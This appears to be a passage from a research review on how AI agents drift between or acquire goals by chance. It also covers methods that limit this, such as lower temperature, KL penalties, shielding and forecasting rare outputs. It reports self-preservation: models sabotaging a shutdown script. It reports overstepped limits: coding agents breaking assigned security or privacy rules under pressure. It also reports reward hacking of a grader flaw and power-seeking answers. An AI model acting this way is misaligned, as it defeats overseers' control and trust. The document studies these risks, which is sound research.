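*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the published data and found a problem with the multiple-choice version of the measure. When a model's most common answer is right, the formula attributes almost all of its error to variance. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine therefore scores 1.000, the maximum, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. Larger models get more questions right, so their scores can rise even if they change their answers less often.

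The researchers then measured inconsistency with four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of three families, and the same was true on GPQA. This leaves little support for the idea that larger models are more erratic, at least on multiple-choice tests.

The link between length and error-incoherence looks more robust. Error-incoherence rose on long questions even though models get fewer of them right, which should tend to lower it. The comparison within questions also held accuracy roughly constant. But the evidence comes from 2025 models, and a test of newer ones would need to cover much longer tasks.

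Graham and colleagues tested newer models for a different kind of inconsistency. They asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, the same 175 questions 20 times each. Another model grouped the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at the same time. A model with stable views may still vary its answers if a question is ambiguous or the model doesn't care about the outcome, so the researchers chose clear questions with high stakes or an obvious right answer, such as whether it was fine to drive home after four beers.

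On average, the 16 models gave the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Each model gave the same position all 20 times on 71% to 94% of the questions. These results suggest that some of the inconsistency in earlier studies came from the questions. They don't prove that the models have stable goals, since 20 short answers can miss rare contradictions and don't show what a model does over a long task.

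Models with narrow extra training were much less consistent. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code, the standard way to produce emergent misalignment, held the equivalent of about 2.4 positions per question. When the researchers asked it 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. When they asked about its goals, one answer expressed a desire for power and another a desire to make the world a better place by breaking rules. These answers are hard to describe as a single new goal. However, the model had also lost 16 percentage points on a school mathematics test, so some of the inconsistency may reflect general damage. In two related models, trained on politically slanted answers about economics, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored consistency.

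Ambiguous instructions can also make a model seem to have a goal it lacks. Graham and colleagues describe an experiment in which models often sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their tasks, which looked like self-preservation. When other researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the tasks, most of the resistance disappeared.

### Agents under pressure to leave their goal

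Researchers can observe goals more directly by giving an agent a goal and then pushing it towards another. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. The models then received news stories and emails containing arguments for the other goal, but no orders to switch to it.

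*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and more emphatic instructions. In the table, a score of 0 means the agent kept to its goal and 1 means it abandoned the goal completely. The two teams calculated their scores somewhat differently.

| Models | Assigned goal | Pressure towards | Steps | Runs per model | Drift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
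| Four from 2024, simple instructions | Profit | Lower emissions | 30 | 20 | 0.51 to 0.93 |
| Four from 2024, simple instructions | Lower emissions | Profit | 30 | 20 | 0.25 to 0.37 |
| Newer models, emphatic instructions | Profit | Lower emissions | 30 | 10 | About 0 |

Part of the improvement comes from the instructions, since telling the 2024 models that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" also greatly reduced their drift. But GPT-4o mini, one of those models, still drifted in the newer test, so the newer models seem more resistant too.

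The agents were worse at returning to a goal after working towards another. Arike and colleagues told agents to pursue profit for a while, as a means to an end, and then switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially even when the profit phase lasted only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no misaligned purchases in 240 runs with profit phases of up to 64 steps, although in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell all of its old investments. If the runs were independent, this result would still be compatible with misaligned purchases in about one in 80 runs.

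To see what caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token. The agents drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main problem. They also ran a test that kept the incoming messages but replaced all the agent's replies with random strings. Agents drifted more as the number of random replies grew. This suggests that agents tend to continue whatever pattern is in their own earlier behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant.

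Such imitation could let an accident reinforce itself, as in Pólya's urn. Once an agent makes a stray purchase, its context contains an example for it to copy. The simulation added to this feedback by sending approving messages to agents that had begun to drift. A real workplace might correct the agent instead, which would reduce the drift.

Menon and colleagues tested this more directly by having newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after 30 steps in which it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal in their own runs, continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Models were generally better at recovering in a simulated emergency room, where they were instructed to put insured patients first but pressured to treat the sickest first.

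These agents did not acquire a new goal, because a copy with an empty context would start with the original goal. But an agent that saves notes for later sessions could carry the change forward, and a second agent could pick it up by taking over the first one's work.

### Consistent drift and scatter between runs

If chance drives the drift, different runs should drift in different directions, whereas if the pressure or the model's own values drive it, most runs should drift in the same direction. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule and 12 tasks in random order, with ten runs for each condition. The code contained comments with arguments against the rule.

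One rule required the agents to favour speed over repeated security checks. GPT-5 mini followed it at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking it in all ten runs. The model drifted far less when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. The drift had a consistent direction, and chance had little effect on where it ended. The same pattern appeared for some other models and rules, with agents usually moving towards security or privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception: it could also stop protecting users' privacy in response to comments.

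The experiments on speed and security also produced a clear case of scatter. One of ten Grok runs broke the rule on all 12 tasks, and the other nine never broke it. If every task had carried an independent 10% risk, we would expect the same 10% average, but the chance of a particular run breaking the rule on all 12 tasks would be one in a trillion. Something therefore made that run different from the others and kept it different. It could have been an early sampled choice, but the order of tasks and the selection of comments also varied between runs. Separating these causes would require repeating the run with the same task order and comments but new sampling.

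Graham and colleagues offer a way of measuring the two kinds of variation together. They asked 20 factual questions in three ways each, for example neutrally, with the offer of a tip and with a threat. They then split the entropy of the answers into two parts:

$$H(G) = I(G;V) + H(G \mid V)$$

G is the position an answer takes, and V is the wording of the question. The first term on the right is the variation associated with the wording, and the second is the scatter that remains when the wording stays the same. In models that varied noticeably, the scatter was several times as large as the effect of the wording. A common direction was much clearer in the coding agents' runs, possibly because those agents faced mounting pressure over many steps.

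Even consistent drift isn't always a fault. According to one comment in the coding experiment, external auditors had found a critical privacy problem and the old practice had to stop immediately. A human engineer might well have obeyed the comment. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators still lack a standard way to distinguish goal drift from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities after new intelligence arrives.

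### Agents that choose their own aims

The agents discussed so far had a goal from the start. In the AI Village, a public project run by the research initiative AI Digest, several language models each have a computer and share a group chat, and every few weeks the organisers let them choose what to do. During one such week in late August 2025, Claude Opus 4 played the number puzzle 2048, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an eight-article newsletter and Gemini 2.5 Pro began documenting faults in the platform (AI Digest, *Pursue whatever you'd like to*). During another in October, the agents' projects included generative art, news digests and a bot for NASA pictures (AI Digest, *Choose your own goal!*, 2025).

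In August, October and December, agents spent a lot of time on supposed computer bugs that were mostly their own mistakes. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) also describes Gemini 2.5 Pro spending two and a half days of the December week trying to receive a single file. The recurrence suggests that the complaints had a more stable cause than chance in a single run. The models may share a tendency to blame their tools, or the platform may be hard for them to use.

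The variety of projects is harder to interpret. The agents were different models, so their choices could reflect different dispositions even if each would make the same choice every time. They also read each other's messages, so one agent's announcement could influence the rest. The organisers' wording mattered too, since according to AI Digest they urged the agents in a free week in February 2026 to keep acting and not to sleep, wait or monitor. The published stories also come partly from summaries written by a language model, and AI Digest warns that these may contain mistakes.

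AI Village's own review of 2025 reports that models from the spring abandoned their goals in favor of spreadsheets, while models from the winter stayed on task. That fits the improvement in the investment simulation, but the project's tasks and set-up also changed over the year. *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an Asterisk article by an outside observer who followed the daily runs, makes clear that the Village isn't a controlled experiment.

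A controlled version would save one agent's state just before the invitation to choose and run 50 copies from that state, with the group chat switched off. If 45 copies started a newsletter, the choice would mostly reflect the model and its context, whereas sampling would explain much more if the copies chose 30 different projects. The researchers could then interrupt each copy and see whether it returned to its project without a reminder.

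Researchers should also let the agents decline to pick a goal, because an agent told to pick one has to name something even if it has no preference. Graham and colleagues cite a forced-choice experiment in which GPT-4o chose the neutral option in every comparison once one was available.

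## Ways to limit and measure chance changes of goal

If a randomly sampled token leads an agent to switch goals, deleting the agent's context undoes the switch. A goal learned in training stays in the weights, so developers have to prevent it or find it before they release the model. The easiest precaution is to reduce randomness, which works much better against switches than against learned goals.

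### Lower temperature and fading exploration

When a website is slow, the agent from the earlier example starts with the database 55% of the time and otherwise with the network. A second model, trained with a different random seed, starts with the network 55% of the time and otherwise with the database. The table shows how often two runs start differently as the temperature falls.

| Temperature | Two runs of the same model | One run of each model |
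|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 21% | 79% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

At temperature 0, sampling cannot make an agent switch goals, but a slight difference between two training runs then determines every choice. A low temperature therefore limits goal switching and makes differences between training runs easier to see, but does not change the goals the agent has learned. It also means that an agent that fails once will probably fail the same way on a second try.

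During training, a lower temperature also gives the model fewer unusual answers to learn from, so it is less likely to stumble on an odd strategy but also less likely to find a good one. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trade-off with entropy, a measure of how varied the model's answers are. Rewarding entropy helped on Countdown, a number puzzle with many correct solutions, and hurt on mathematics problems with few correct solutions. Penalising it had the opposite effect. The paper's method favours unlikely answers only when they are correct, and it improved results on both kinds of task in models with up to 8 billion parameters. This should slow the loss of equally good strategies, although the study measured the variety of solutions, not of goals.

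Exploration can also start high and fade, but how fast it fades matters. Suppose an agent with two options acts at random with probability 1/t at step t, picking either option with equal chance when it does. After a million steps, the chance that it has never tried the option it values less is only 0.06%, and by then its choices are almost never random. If the probability fades as 1/t² instead, the chance of never trying that option stays above 35% however long training lasts.

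The slower schedule limits switching in the finished agent and gives it a chance to correct an early misjudgment. But correction can take very long, because the agent can expect only three or four random tries of the neglected option between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000. If two goals are equally rewarded, neither extra tries nor a good baseline can determine which one the agent will pursue.

### Repeating a run exactly

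Even at temperature 0, a language model may give different answers to the same request. Computers round their sums, so the order of addition can change the last digit. In standard floating-point arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while starting with 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6.

Small rounding differences can lead a language model to give different answers to the same prompt. Rounding alone doesn't explain this, because a graphics processor can repeat the same multiplication 1,000 times with identical results, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the lab traced the main cause to batching. A server handles several requests together, and the order in which it adds numbers depends on how many requests there are. The resulting difference in rounding can tip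 a near-tie between two tokens, after which the answers diverge. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) deals with another cause, the splitting of a model across several processors, by fixing the order in which they combine their results.

Early methods of making output exactly repeatable were slow. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for repeatability could cut a whole batch's throughput by 56%, because every request in the batch had to use the slower method. The system in *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) was much faster than existing repeatable modes. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, while those modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

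Rounding differences can also disturb reinforcement learning. One program usually samples the answers and another calculates the updates, and the two may assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. When Xin and colleagues made the probabilities match exactly, training stayed stable in a case where it collapsed with the standard software. Sampling took only 3% longer per token.

Exact computation removes one small source of run-to-run variation, but it doesn't make the resulting goal good. Suppose one seed in 500 produces a maze agent with a strange preference, and a developer happens to use that seed. Every exact repeat would produce the same strange agent, so a hundred repeats would count as one observation and provide no evidence about the other 499 seeds.

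A developer also cannot rely on a seed that worked well for one model to work well for the next. Adding data or changing the network changes the effect of the same random numbers, and Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight early in training was enough to lead a run to a different solution.

Exact repeats are much more useful for finding causes, because they let researchers vary one source of chance while everything else stays the same.

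### Penalising distance from the original model

Developers can also make it costly for training to move a model far from its starting point. In training from human feedback, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the usual objective as reward minus a KL-divergence penalty:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

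Here y is a whole output, r(y) is its reward, π₀ is the original policy and β is the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective is the original one, reweighted:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective equals β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*, so π* is the solution.

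If two goals earn the same reward, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so they keep the ratio they had in the original model. Without the penalty, chance can settle the split between them, because every split earns the same reward. The penalty pulls a run back when it drifts from the original ratio, which limits both the acquisition of goals by drift and the variation among runs that start from the same model. It also preserves the original model's faults, since an unwanted goal that started with 99% of the probability keeps its lead over an equally rewarded alternative.

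The penalty helps less when the odd behaviour gets more reward. Suppose one output in a million exploits a flaw in the grader and gets a reward of 1, while all others get 0. The table shows how common the exploit is in the best policy.

| Penalty strength β | Share of outputs that use the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% |

*ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used a penalty strength of 0.001. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because real training rescales the rewards and applies the penalty token by token. Even so, such a weak penalty seems unlikely to stop a model from adopting an exploit it has found.

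### How common a rare behaviour can become

A hard cap on KL divergence gives a guarantee that holds whatever the reward. Suppose a behaviour has probability q in the original model and p after training. The cheapest way to bring about this change is to multiply the probability of every output showing the behaviour by p/q, and of every other output by (1 − p)/(1 − q). Any unevenness within either group only adds to the divergence. A policy within a cap of δ must therefore satisfy

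$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\;\le\;\delta$$

KL divergence calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Under a cap of 1 nat, a behaviour that starts at one output in a million can rise to nearly one in ten. If p is 9.5%, the first term is 1.09 and the second is −0.09, so the total is almost exactly 1 nat.

| Cap on whole outputs | Highest share, from one in a million | Highest share, from one in a billion |
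|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 5 nats | 41% | 27% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 52% |

It makes little difference if the behaviour starts out a thousand times rarer, because the calculation uses only the logarithm of its starting probability. To keep the one-in-a-million behaviour below one in 10,000, a developer would need a cap of about 0.00036 nats. But under that cap, training couldn't change any probability by more than about 1.3 percentage points, so the model would learn very little.

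Common goals are even easier to change. If the original model pursues each of two goals half the time, moving it entirely to one of them produces a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Two runs could both stay under a cap of 1 nat and end up always pursuing different goals. Unlike a penalty, a cap doesn't push the model back toward its original behavior while it stays within the limit.

The cap must also apply to the whole output, since an average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a model to play a teacher in conversations of 256 tokens, and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. With a cap of 20 nats per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned the teacher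 half the maximum reward.

The first few silences accounted for most of the budget used. After that, more silence was a likely continuation even under the original model, so it used almost none. With 10 nats, the teacher could only partly maintain its silence. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silences were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Another language model rated the original model's teaching better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agents and 85% with the 10-nat agents.

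Reward explains this habit better than luck does, although the team discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because it learned so little. The experiment is still a warning about chance changes of goal, because one early departure can use many nats while everything that follows from it uses few.

Some developers also replace the reference model during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) did so periodically, using a recent copy of the model, because the penalty had come to dominate the updates. This lets learning continue but leaves no limit on the total distance from the original model. With a cap of 1 nat and a reset after each stage, a one-in-a-million behaviour could reach 9.5% in the first stage, 68% in the second and 100% in the third.

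### When a tiny KL divergence is already too much

Kwa and colleagues raised a deeper objection to relying on KL divergence. They treat the measured reward as the true value of an output plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if enormous errors are rare but not exponentially rare. They proved that, in this case, some policies have an arbitrarily high measured reward and almost no KL divergence from the original policy, but are no better in true value. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

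The proof makes extreme rewards just likely enough to raise the average noticeably. If rewards above t occur with probability 1/t, they add about 1 or more to the average. The table shows the KL divergence that results from this change for two kinds of tail.

| Threshold t | Heavy tail, original probability 1/t³ | Light tail, original probability e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 nats | 0.68 nats |
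| 1,000 | 0.013 nats | 0.99 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003 nats | 1.00 nats |

The number of nats required stays close to 1 with a light tail but falls towards zero with a heavy tail, so no cap is low enough in the heavy-tailed case.

It is less clear that this happens in practice. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. The team also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high rewards. The best one was so unlikely that using it in 1% of answers would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They also note that training might not find the bad policies even if they exist, and that a bounded reward rules out the problem. A grader that gives only 0 or 1 is therefore safe from this failure, though the bound on rare behaviours still applies.

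Later work has looked for limits that treat rare outputs more strictly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study the Rényi divergence, which comes in different orders. At order 2 it is

$$D_2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\ln\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Squaring π(y) heavily penalises a large increase in the probability of a rare output. With a cap of 1 on this divergence, the one-in-a-million behaviour can rise only to about 0.13%, compared with 9.5% under the KL cap. Zhang and colleagues proved that a Rényi cap keeps the average reward finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards. The drawback is that the cap restricts a useful strategy the model rarely tries as tightly as an equally rare harmful one.

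They also trained a small language model on rewards they had artificially made heavy-tailed. With a KL penalty, a stronger reward model's rating of the answers rose and then fell during training. With Rényi penalties, it generally rose and levelled off. In another test, a model learned to produce meaningless token sequences that a reward model rated highly. Heavy-tailed rewards appeared there without any rescaling, and the Rényi penalty again helped. In both tests, however, the final ratings came from another reward model, not a person.

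*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more general reason to limit optimisation. In its formal model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect reward causes a catastrophe unless the reward contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. A less informative reward can still be useful if a KL-type term limits the agent's capability.

Such limits can hinder ordinary training. Huang and colleagues continued training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from its best point, using penalties of different strengths. Strengths of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed a decline in performance on new problems. A strength of 1 prevented the decline but also stopped the model from improving.

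Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that KL divergence increases only slightly when a model abandons something. Dropping an approach that the model uses 20% of the time adds only 0.22 nats, and an intended goal could disappear with an equally small increase. Their remedy was to add one correct answer from the reference model to each group of training answers, which kept reinforcing the old approaches. With this change, the model continued to improve.

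*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength depends on the subject, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. Developers therefore have a reason to omit the penalty, even though it would keep a model from drifting between equally rewarded goals.

### Forbidding actions

Safe-exploration methods restrict what an agent may do while it learns. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its reward while keeping the average of some cost below a limit:

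$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]\le d$$

Training usually enforces a limit on violations by subtracting a penalty for each one from the reward, and raising the penalty whenever the average number of violations is too high. This controls the average but doesn't rule out individual violations. If the limit is one violation per 1,000 episodes, the agent can commit 1,000 violations in a million episodes and still satisfy it. The agent may also exceed the limit while it is still learning to stay within it.

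Shielding is a stricter method, in which a separate program checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces any that could lead to a forbidden outcome. In a maze with a lava pit, the shield would block every step into the lava. This guarantee is only as reliable as the rule defining forbidden outcomes and the shield's model of the maze. A cautious shield may also block useful exploration.

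Writing the rules is hard when nobody can list everything that could go wrong. Cohen and colleagues proved a result about an agent that infers the rules from a trusted person's behaviour. The agent considers every plausible model of that person and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns it. If three models give an action probabilities of 5%, 2% and 0%, the agent gives it 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help.

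With high probability, the correct model of the person is always among the plausible ones. In that case, an agent with a finite KL divergence from this cautious policy will never do anything the person would never do. Requests for help also become rare over time. But Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to calculate the cautious policy for a real language model, and an agent kept close to human behaviour may lose some of its superhuman ability.

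None of these methods controls which goal the agent learns. An agent that tracks green and one that tracks red can both stay out of the lava and reach the yellow line, so a shield around the lava gives neither an advantage. The shield also doesn't prevent run-to-run variation or stop the agent from switching between goals it can pursue with permitted actions. The agent may not have learned to avoid lava, in which case it could walk in once someone removed the shield.

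Blocking an action can prevent a model from acquiring a goal by accident, but only when developers foresee the accident. If a model can't edit its own tests, no lucky sample can earn a reward for doing so. To influence the model's choice between permitted goals, developers have to make those goals earn different rewards, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin in some levels. More varied training reduces the reward for habits that work in only one environment, but van der Weij and colleagues predict that it also favours reward-seeking.

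### How many training runs would reveal an odd one?

Prevention is imperfect, so developers also need to know how often a training procedure produces an agent with a strange goal. If a fraction f of runs produce such an agent, the chance that none of n independent runs will produce one is (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Frequency of the odd agent | Chance that 5 runs miss it | Chance that 100 runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
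|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 59% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 37% | 299 |
| 1 in 500 | 99% | 82% | 1,497 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.95% | 99% | 29,956 |

A few good runs are weak evidence that failures are rare. If five runs all turn out well, a failure rate as high as 45% is still compatible with the data at the usual 95% level. A single outlier also doesn't establish how often such outliers occur. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found one odd agent among the 512 they trained, which is compatible with a true frequency anywhere from about one in 20,000 to one in 90.

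These calculations also assume that the tests would expose the odd agent. An agent that strongly prefers a white gem to a yellow line looks normal until someone offers it both. If the tests catch only half of such agents, a developer needs about twice as many runs.

On one graphics processor, 1,500 runs would take about six weeks in the simplified maze and almost seven years in the original. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider such an experiment infeasible for frontier models. If one run occupied a large data centre for two months, 1,500 runs would take 250 years in one data centre, or two months in 1,500 data centres.

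Researchers can test whether a change in the training procedure, such as more exploration or a stronger KL penalty, makes runs more alike. They can train a small model many times with the change and many times without it, using the same kind of network, data and reward throughout. To tell whether the result might apply to a larger model, they should repeat the comparison at several sizes and look for a trend.

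The frequency of odd goals in the small models wouldn't carry over directly to large ones. A model that can't understand that it has a grader can't learn to please one, so some outliers may exist only in large models. For example, a study of small models could have missed the misalignment that Schreiber and Goldstein found with both seeds in two very large models.

Another option is to take one large pretrained model and repeat only a short final stage of training. This keeps the large model's abilities and takes far less compute than training from scratch. But it measures only the variation that arises in the final stage, and all the copies will share any chance effects of pretraining.

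### Forecasting rare outputs from one model

Questioning a finished model many times takes much less computation than training many models, and researchers can extrapolate from the model's near-misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that a query that gets a safe answer in one test may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability.

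Researchers can calculate the probability of some behaviours directly from the model's token probabilities. For others, they estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query. They then use the pattern among the ten most dangerous queries in a test to predict how dangerous the worst query will be in a much larger set.

A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a given behaviour. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −ln Q(n) often falls as a power of n. Suppose Q is one in a million for n = 100 and one in 10,000 for n = 1,000. Then −ln Q has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Under the power law, each further tenfold increase in n lowers it by another third, so Q is about 0.2% for n = 10,000 and 1.7% for n = 100,000. Researchers can therefore use a test in which no query seemed dangerous to predict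 that a deployment of 100,000 queries will contain one that produces the behaviour in about one of every 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts by running the larger sets of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of their forecasts for the worst query were that close. Their method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries.

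They also tested choices closer to what people mean by a dangerous goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option would gain it power, keep it running or copy its weights elsewhere. The researchers used 100,000 versions of the instructions that set up the assistant. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. In the harder cases, where no instruction in the small test had made the bad option the likelier choice, the errors were 14 and 18 points respectively.

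A factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a serious risk, but it is far better than concluding that the risk is zero from a test that found no failures. Small risks can also add up. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

The forecasts assume that people will ask the same kinds of questions after release as in the test. The largest query sets were at most about a thousand times the size of the small ones, whereas real use can involve billions of queries. Measuring the probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues collected at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in total.

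The method measures how one model's outputs vary with the query and the sampling, so it is most relevant to goal switching. It doesn't reduce any of the three kinds of change, and a rare power-seeking answer doesn't show that the model would competently pursue power over a long task. To forecast switches, researchers would have to score whole tasks by the outcome the agent steered towards.

It also can't detect differences between training runs. Suppose one run in 500 produces a model that seeks power in half of its tasks, and the other 499 produce models that never do. A developer who trained one of the 499 could test it perfectly and correctly forecast no power-seeking. But that forecast wouldn't apply to the next model trained by the same procedure, which would still have a one-in-500 chance of seeking power in half of its tasks.
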